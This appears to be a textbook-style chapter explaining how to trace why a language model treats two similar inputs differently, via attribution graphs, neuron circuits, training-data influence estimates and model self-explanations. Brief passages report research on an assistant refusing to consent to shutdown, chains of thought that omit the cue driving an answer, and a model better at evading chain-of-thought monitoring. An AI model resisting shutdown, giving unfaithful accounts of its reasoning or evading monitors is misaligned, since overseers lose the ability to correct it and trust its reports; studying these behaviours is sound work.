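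A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, instead of rebuilding an activation. It does this through a long list of features, most of them zero, so we can follow the computation through the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most, so the labels are interpretations.

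### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. To build one, researchers first replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model. Wherever its results differ from the original's, they add an error node, which is a correction with no interpretation. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. These patterns determine how much information each token takes from the others.

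*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that when the attention patterns and the other nonlinear steps are frozen, the influence of one feature on another is a product of three factors. These are the direction the first feature adds to the residual stream, the effect of the frozen layers in between, and the direction the second feature responds to. Multiplying this product by the first feature's activation gives its contribution to the second feature's input on this prompt. Suppose a "children" feature with an activation of 2 has a connection of 0.6 to an "emergency" feature, and a "recent failure" feature with an activation of 1.5 has a connection of 0.4. They contribute 1.2 and 0.6. If an error node contributes −0.2, the total input to the "emergency" feature is 1.6, leaving out any constant.

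These contributions add up exactly, but only because much of the network is held fixed. In the real network, removing the word "nursery" might also change the attention patterns and which other features are active. The graph can't predict those changes, for the same reason that a slope can't predict the effect of a large edit.

The full graph is too big to read, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes keeping the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the final logit, and the connections that account for 95% of the effect between features. Researchers then group similar features into supernodes, such as one for all the features that respond to Texas.

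Labelling and grouping the features in one graph by hand can take one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model instead, which cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. They tested it on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The language model found a group of features for that step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the language model missed them. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

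### Comparing two graphs

In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to finish a sentence by naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have inferred Texas first or memorised a similar sentence. Their graph contained both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. They then made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which gives us a contrast pair.

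| Part of the graph | Dallas prompt | Oakland prompt |
|---|---|---|
| City | Dallas | Oakland |
| State | Texas | California |
| Task | capital, say a capital | capital, say a capital |
| Answer | say Austin | say Sacramento |

The features in the third row explain why both answers are capitals, but not why the answers differ. The state features are the best candidates for explaining the difference. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Exchanging the "say Austin" and "say Sacramento" features would be much less informative, because those features come so late in the computation that they nearly amount to the answer.

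The team ran this experiment in the original model, which matters because the graph describes only the replacement. They also suppressed each group of features separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", while suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected the Texas features. Not all agreement with the graph counts as evidence, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer are bound to match. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer. The suppression also set features to a negative multiple of their original value, which may push activations outside their normal range.

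Patel and colleagues repeated the test on an open model, Gemma-2-2B, using their 100 questions. Doubling the activations of the features for the intermediate step made the correct answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely, including on questions the model had originally got wrong. Some of those errors may therefore have occurred because the intermediate step was present but too weak.

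For any contrast pair, we should build both graphs with the same transcoder and pruning threshold, and trace both back from the same logit margin. We then sort the features into those equally active on A and B, those active on both but to different degrees, and those active on only one. Pruning may have removed an active feature from one graph, so we should check the activations before calling a feature absent. Finally, we choose the earliest group that seems to account for the difference, write down the answers we expect, and exchange the group's activations between A and B in both directions.

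### A known name and an invented one

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same approach to a famous name, Michael Jordan, and an invented one, Michael Batkin. A model should answer a question about the first and decline to answer the same question about the second. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the mechanism they identified in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Declining is the default rather than a response to detecting an unfamiliar name. The features for "can't answer" stay active unless "known entity" features suppress them, which happens for "Michael Jordan" but not for "Michael Batkin".

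This suggests that some hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) occur when a name is familiar to the model but the relevant fact is missing. Suppose a minor politician's name appeared in the training data often enough that it activates the known-entity features, but the model never learned where she was born. Those features turn off the default refusal, and the model still has to produce a next token, so it names a plausible town. This explanation doesn't cover hallucinations unrelated to names, such as mistakes in arithmetic.

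If this account is right, suppressing the known-entity features on the Jordan prompt should bring back the refusal. Activating them on the Batkin prompt should remove the refusal, but the model would have to make up an answer because no true one exists. Getting the Jordan answer on the Batkin prompt would also require the stored facts about Jordan.

According to the forum post, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B and tested them with interventions, though only in English. The post's own analysis found features shared between languages in layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but changing the entity features still affected its answers. This fits the idea that recognizing an entity is separate from recalling correct facts about it.

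The example also shows why one graph may not be enough. An attribution graph includes only active features. If a familiar name turns the "can't answer" features off completely, the Jordan graph lacks them and the Batkin graph lacks the known-entity features, so neither graph contains the connection that explains the difference. We would have to notice that each group appears only where the other is absent, then calculate the connection from the transcoder's weights or activate one group on the other prompt.

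### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even they capture only a small part of what the model did. In one poem, they found that Haiku had planned to end a line with "rabbit" before it began writing the line, but they found features for such planning in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

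Error nodes at least show part of what the features miss. If most of the difference between A's and B's margins passes through error nodes, we shouldn't explain it with the few features that have good labels.

Frozen attention is a bigger problem for contrast pairs. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary, an attention head copies "Mary" because it attends to her name rather than John's. A graph of this kind could show that the information came from "Mary", but not why the head attended there. If A and B differ mainly in where the heads attend, the two graphs include that difference without explaining it. Researchers have started on this problem. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites work on tracing attention through interactions between features. In the meantime, we can patch attention patterns from one run into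 the other.

Outside researchers can now make these graphs for open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes circuit-tracer, an open-source program that computes them, and Neuronpedia, a website that displays them for selected models.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, checked the method against a mechanism that other researchers had worked out. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

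The features found through the graph also promoted larger numbers, but most did not follow the rule as closely as the neurons had. One of the most influential promoted high numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and there may be many others that cover different years. A general rule in the network can therefore look like a collection of special cases in the graph, so it is worth trying several starting years before deciding what a feature does.

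### Circuits made of neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder is a second model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could trace circuits through the original neurons instead. They used contrast pairs such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". For each type of sentence, they used 300 pairs to select the most important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the selection on 40 held-out pairs.

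The test replaces every other neuron's activation with its average and measures how much of the logit margin remains:

faithfulness = (m circuit − m none) / (m model − m none)

Here m none is the margin when all neurons have average activations. If the full model's margin is 4, the circuit's is 3.8 and m none is 0.5, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they set only the circuit's neurons to their average activations and left the rest unchanged. If the margin falls to 0.7, the same formula gives 0.06, so the other neurons produce little of the margin on their own.

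About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, a size comparable to that of circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had reached a different conclusion partly because they examined the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The other improvement was Arora and colleagues' new attribution method, which freezes the nonlinear steps, much as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass instead of the ten that their version of integrated gradients needed. They also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step in the capitals task, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

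Anyone with an open model can therefore compare A and B without first training a transcoder. However, subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because we have to work out what each of the 200 neurons does.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay that most individual neurons can be interpreted. He had helped establish the opposite view. In 2023, researchers on a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. More recently, he audited Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

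Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. He thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to V-shaped contours, which both pictures contain. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. On his account, a neuron comes to respond to related meanings, whereas superposition would put unrelated ones together because they rarely interfere. He found that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 were interpretable, but that 99–100% of them were easy to interpret after he changed the design and kept the model's size and training data the same.

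thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a largely favourable review, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. A fairer comparison appears in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself. The network hasn't changed since 2023, so this rise must come from better tools or a more generous standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suspects the standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his view that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata himself says that the percentage depends on where one sets the thresholds, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

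For a contrast pair, whether a label predicts what the neuron does on A and B matters more than whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that followed the essay, tested this kind of prediction on another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is much easier than telling A from B, because random text seldom mentions a nursery, whereas requests A and B are nearly identical. A description that separates a nursery from a cookery book may not separate it from a garage.

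In another test, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They take this as evidence that the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe, account for most of the model's performance. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so particular predictions can change a lot even when it barely rises. When the model scores two answers almost equally, the weak activations may determine which one it predicts.

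That result also came from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. We don't need to read all of these to explain a contrast pair, since many will be about equally active on A and B. The remaining differences could still be many and individually tiny, like the 10,000 pixel changes that together flipped a prediction. The post does not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

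Neuron labels may improve if they describe what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel of John. The two share only the word "John", which the neuron promotes. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Such labels are useful for contrast pairs because a neuron changes the margin through what it adds to the output.

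Even with good labels for every neuron, we might not be able to predict what the network will do. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron can have an innocent meaning alone but play a different role in combination with others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Unexpected failures often occur on unusual inputs like these.

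With better labels, researchers could form hypotheses faster by inspecting a network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. But inspection can miss faults. Pomerleau could draw every weight of ALVINN's four hidden units, but the pictures showed nothing obviously wrong with the network that had never learned to turn left. He found that fault by testing the network on a road that required a left turn.

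## Looking for the cause in the training data

Even a complete account of the neurons that separate A from B would not explain why the network has them. If a neuron for children raises the margin for "urgent", some training examples probably gave it that role. We therefore look for the training examples that made the network treat A and B differently.

### The ideal test

The direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the network and run both inputs again. In the repair-request example, the margins were 2 on A and −1 on B, a difference of 3. Suppose we remove 500 old requests that mention children, and the new margins are −0.4 and −1.2. The difference has shrunk to 0.8, so those requests account for most of the original difference. If the new margins are −0.2 and −3.2 instead, A's prediction has flipped but the difference is still 3. In that case, the 500 requests pushed the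 network towards "urgent" on both inputs, so they don't explain why it treated A and B differently. As a control, we should also retrain without 500 randomly chosen requests.

Both networks need the same starting weights and the same order of examples, or differences caused by the random seed will obscure those caused by the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call this single-model attribution in *MAGIC*, because with the randomness fixed, the predictions depend only on the data. Averaging over many seeds instead shows what the training procedure tends to learn from the data, which may not be what this network learned.

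Testing a million examples one at a time would take a million training runs, so researchers estimate the effects.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing one training example. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) starts its derivation from weights that minimise the average loss over N training examples. At that minimum, the gradients of the examples' losses sum to zero.

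We first need the gradient of the loss on z, the example we want to remove. This gradient, ∇L(z), gives the slope of that loss with respect to each weight. Without z, the weights would settle at a new point, where the gradients of the remaining examples sum to zero.

How far the weights move depends on the curvature of the average loss, or how quickly its slope changes. The weights move less where the curvature is higher, because a smaller movement changes the slope by the amount needed. If the network had only one weight, we would divide (1/N)∇L(z) by the curvature. Because it has many, we multiply by the inverse of the Hessian, H, which is a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights. The weights therefore change by about (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z).

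The last factor is the gradient of the output we want to explain. Researchers usually take the loss on a test input, but the logit margin m works as well:

change in m after removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose a model has one weight θ, outputs θ for every input, and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each number z. It learns their average, 3. For the 6, the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature and the slope of the output are both 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 changes the output by ⅓ × (−3) = −1, to 2. The actual output would be 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The predicted change is a third too small because the formula ignores how removing an example changes the curvature. With 1,000 examples, the error would be 0.1%.

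### Ranking examples by the difference

For a contrast pair, we replace m with the margin on A minus the margin on B. The score is then the example's influence on A's margin minus its influence on B's. In this invented table, a positive number means that including the request raised the margin for "urgent".

| Training request and its label | Influence on A | Influence on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
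| "No heat in the whole building", urgent | +0.30 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| "Nursery boiler is out", urgent | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| "Garage heater still broken", routine | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.08 |

Ranking by influence on A alone would put the first request at the top, although that request has almost no effect on the contrast. This ranking would also miss the third request, which matters because it lowered B's margin.

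*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar subtraction on small language models, but between two answers rather than two inputs. It took the difference between each training sentence's influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and its influence on an incorrect one, "The boy hurt herself". For two of the four grammatical patterns studied, including this one, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training sentences. For the other two, and for facts, ranking the training sentences by the difference gave fairly similar results to ranking them by influence on the correct sentence alone.

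### Other ways to estimate the effect

The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody calculates it in full. The fastest approximation ignores curvature and measures how similar two gradients are. K-FAC is more accurate. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC is a refined version of K-FAC.

Datamodels avoid the Hessian. They work like LIME, but with training examples in place of parts of the input. We train a new network on each random subset of the data, then fit the weighted sum to the margins. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) regard datamodels as a kind of oracle for predicting the results of retraining, but note that they may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of networks.

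TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues, approximates the network near its trained weights with a linear model that represents each example by its gradient. It multiplies the gradients by a table of random numbers to shorten them while roughly preserving their similarities. It then applies a known formula for simple linear classifiers, averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on an image task and a language task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

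MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Each example starts with a weight of 1 in the loss, and the method finds the slope of the final output with respect to each weight. Removing a group sets its weights to 0, so the predicted change is minus the sum of the group's slopes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) that one such calculation can cover any weighted combination of predictions, so a contrast pair needs only one, for A's margin minus B's.

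| Method | What it approximates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | A small adjustment to the finished weights | Estimating the curvature, then a gradient for every training example |
| Datamodels | The average result of retraining on part of the data | Tens of thousands of training runs or more |
| TRAK | The same average, using a linear model | A handful of training runs and a gradient per example in each |
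| MAGIC | The result of repeating one training run with the same seed | 3 to 5 times the computing of training, for each output |

### How well the estimates predict retraining

To check a method, researchers usually remove random groups of training examples, retrain the network, and calculate the rank correlation between the outputs the method predicted and the actual outputs. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means the method did no better than chance.

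| What the researchers removed | Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data, small image network | Best earlier methods | 0.25 |
| 1% of the data, small image network | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| 1% of the data, fine-tuning of Gemma-2B | Best earlier methods | No better than chance |
| 1% of the data, fine-tuning of Gemma-2B | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Groups from a full training run, 86-million-weight language model | MAGIC with clipping | 0.17 and 0.22 |
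| Groups from 100 steps of training, 152-million-weight language model | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The first four rows come from Ilyas and Engstrom. Their comparison somewhat favours MAGIC because they fixed the seed. MAGIC is designed for that setting, whereas TRAK, one of the earlier methods, tries to predict an average over seeds. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed 20% of the data than when they removed 1%.

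The last two rows come from Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, who trained models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. MAGIC's running gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the full run of 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the gradient kept the scores finite, but they still didn't predict the results of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom had warned that MAGIC needs smooth training, in which a small change to the data causes only a small change in the slopes, and that many standard procedures aren't smooth. Fine-tuning a finished model is much easier for MAGIC than a long run from random weights.

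Lee and colleagues also found that a ranking of individual blocks of text was almost useless for another run. When they changed the seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the correlation between rankings was at most 0.09. Patterns for whole kinds of data did carry over. They confirmed that worked examples were important by deleting them and continuing training from a checkpoint. The model then solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion and 139 after deleting code traces. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

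For a contrast pair, it therefore makes sense to use the scores to suggest a kind of example, such as requests that mention children, and then retrain the model without any examples of that kind. We should also choose the estimation method in advance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could otherwise pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

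### What influence functions measure

In 2020, Basu and others found that influence functions often fail to predict the effects of retraining deep networks, and called them fragile. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues accepted this finding but disputed that it shows influence functions are fragile. They trained five kinds of image network on handwritten digits and deleted random training examples one at a time. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12.

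"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" traces most of the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to three causes. Retraining starts from the original random weights and may reach a different solution, whereas the estimate starts from the finished network. The damping term that makes the Hessian invertible also holds the weights near their present values. Finally, most training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from further training rather than from removing the example.

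Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are accurate answers to another question: how would the finished network change if we made it fit z less well but kept its other predictions about the same? In symbols, the new weights θ′ minimise

(1/N) Σ D(new outputs, old outputs) − (1/N) L(z, θ′) + (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

where D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved, and λ sets the penalty for moving the weights. When they solved this problem directly, the rank correlation with the influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.99.

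This is a good defence of the calculation, and the adjusted question is often enough for finding mislabelled examples. It is less helpful for a contrast pair, where we want to know whether the network would have distinguished A from B if it had never seen the nursery requests. The adjustment starts from a network that already has a neuron for children and is meant to leave everything else in place. Grosse and colleagues, who use the same reformulation, expect their estimates to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. MAGIC's success on short runs also shows that the result of retraining is sometimes predictable, so unpredictability can't explain all the older estimates' failures.

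### Results on large language models

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, when the previous record was 300 million. In one test case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

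They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This could explain some contrast pairs. A model might complete "The capital of Poland is" correctly but fail on "Warsaw is the capital of" if the training text nearly always mentioned the country first.

These results are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against answers to the adjusted question rather than by retraining the model. They also searched only part of the training data, considered only the MLP weights, and left out fine-tuning, which strongly affects how a deployed assistant answers.

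Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain, with much smaller models and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, confirmed that a new model no longer learned it, and checked whether influence functions applied to the original model would find the removed sentences. At best, 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right pattern for cases like "There are few cars". The best figures were only 30% for reflexive pronouns and 35% for facts. A keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, presumably because the sentences in each pair differ only in a word such as "himself".

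The other high-scoring sentences were often more loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". But some were artefacts, such as the short fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored high partly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length.

According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and others studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights in 2025 and found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30–55% of cases. The largest model in the retraining checks described here is Gemma-2B, and that check covered only fine-tuning. We therefore don't know how well any of these methods would work on a current commercial model.

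### When no single example matters

Near-duplicates are back-up causes for one another, so if the data contain 40 copies of the nursery request, each gets a score near zero even if together they produce most of the contrast. Park and colleagues train on random subsets partly to handle duplicates, which helps when there are few copies. If an example has two copies, a random half of the data omits both about a quarter of the time, but if it has ten, all are omitted only about once in 1,024 times. Grouping near-duplicates first and removing each group together is safer.

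The effect may also come from thousands of examples that have little in common. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many passages. In that case no short list of examples explains the effect, as with the 10,000 tiny pixel changes, but we can still look for a property that many of them share. If 60% of the 500 highest-scoring requests mention children, compared with 2% of all requests, a reasonable next test is to retrain without the requests that mention children.

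Even after a thorough deletion, a model may still learn to make the same prediction in other ways. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it correctly predicted about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact it had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model on the remaining text. The new model got 261 of those facts wrong but still predicted about 400 correctly. It also correctly predicted about 160 facts that the first model had got wrong. They trained only one model on each version of the data, with the examples in a different order, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

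### When the data are hidden

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on most commercial models, because the companies publish neither the weights nor the training data. They can look for the same contrast in an open model with public data, though the cause there may be different. They can also search public text for passages that resemble A or B, but a resemblance doesn't show that a passage influenced the model.

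A more informative experiment is to fine-tune one copy of an open model on the suspected kind of example and another on the same amount of unrelated text. If the difference between A's and B's margins grows only in the first copy, such examples can produce the contrast. Someone with access to the commercial model's training data would still have to check whether they did so there.

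## Asking the model to explain itself

Anyone who can use a commercial language model can ask it why it treated A and B differently, even without access to its weights or training data. The reply is only a hypothesis, so we use it to predict the model's answers to edited inputs, then run the model on those inputs to check the predictions.

### From a reason to a prediction

The model processed A and B separately, so it is best to ask about each prediction in its own conversation first. A prompt that contains both is a new input, and the model may just list the visible differences between A and B. Asking several times is also worthwhile, because the model may give a different reason each time.

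Next, someone who hasn't seen the results writes down the answers that the model's reason implies for several edited inputs. We run those inputs under the same conditions as the originals and count how many of the model's answers match. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to such inputs.

Suppose a language model sorts the repair requests and explains that A is urgent "because young children are affected". An observer who believes this explanation expects the model to answer "urgent" if children use the room and "routine" otherwise. An observer who hasn't seen it assumes the model will call every edited version of A urgent.

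| Edited version of A | Expected from the explanation | Expected without it | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage, last night | routine | urgent | routine |
| Attic, last night | routine | urgent | routine |
| Playroom, last night | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| Crèche, last night | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| Nursery, last week | urgent | urgent | routine |
| Playroom, last week | urgent | urgent | routine |

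The first observer is right four times out of six and the second only twice. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the score is (4/6 − 2/6) / (1 − 2/6) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the errors. A score of 0 would mean the explanation didn't help, and a negative score would mean it misled the observer.

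The two remaining errors are more useful than the score because they show that the model's reason left out when the heating failed. In both cases, it had failed last week. A better hypothesis is that the model makes this prediction only when there are children and the failure is recent, which we can test on a held-out pair.

Sometimes an observer's prediction fails for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model explains, by comparing weights, that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The observer then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation didn't cover. Edits that stay close to the original input avoid this problem.

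### Reasons that leave out the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to sway models' answers, then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoned step by step through multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A. In others, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 sets of reasoning problems fell by up to 36 percentage points. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers, but only one of the 426 that the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

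Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. The researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These rates are much higher than one in 426, though the hints and scoring were different. Most of the chains of thought in these cases still omitted the hint, a known cause of the answer.

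Mayne and colleagues point out that planted cues influence stronger models less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. More recent tests therefore also cover other behaviour. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures monitorability, which is how well a second model can work out what Astra did by reading its chain of thought. In some of the tests, the evaluators change Astra's input, for example by adding a hint, and the second model judges whether the change influenced the answer.

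Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. According to OpenAI, this is mainly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote long chains of thought. In two others it remained, because Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the change to the input even though the change had shifted its answers. In one of those two, which added a patient's opinion to health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so we should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

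Stronger models may also need to write less down. In a test included in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute measured how well models solve mathematics problems without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be even harder to monitor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi discusses OpenAI's finding that it is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

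### Evidence that explanations help

An explanation can omit part of the cause and still improve predictions, as in the repair-request example. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations improve predictions for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. They paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, rather than inventing edits. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation for the first.

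Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the errors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran a similar comparison using both people and language models to make the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

To test whether the benefit came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is consistent but small, and explanations from outside models,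 which had no access to the original computation, provided most of the benefit. Other models are therefore also worth asking for hypotheses about a contrast pair.

These averages include explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened between 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the model. In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a choice between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and gave the explanation that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

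The principle applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why the choices differed. We can reject such an explanation before running any edits, because a contrastive explanation has to cite something that differs between A and B. But each model answered each question only once, so we should repeat both versions before concluding that the pedestrians' sex made the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

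The benefit also varied by subject, with explanations removing 42.8% of errors on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. A self-explanation is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but its plausibility adds little evidence that it is right. The cause it gives needs the same two-way test as any other proposed cause.

### Training a model to report experiments on itself

If a model's ordinary explanations are unreliable, researchers can train it on explanations they have checked by experiment. Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, trained models to predict the results of activation patching. They patched activations between prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. They then trained a copy of the model to predict both results from the prompt, the location of the patch and the activation.

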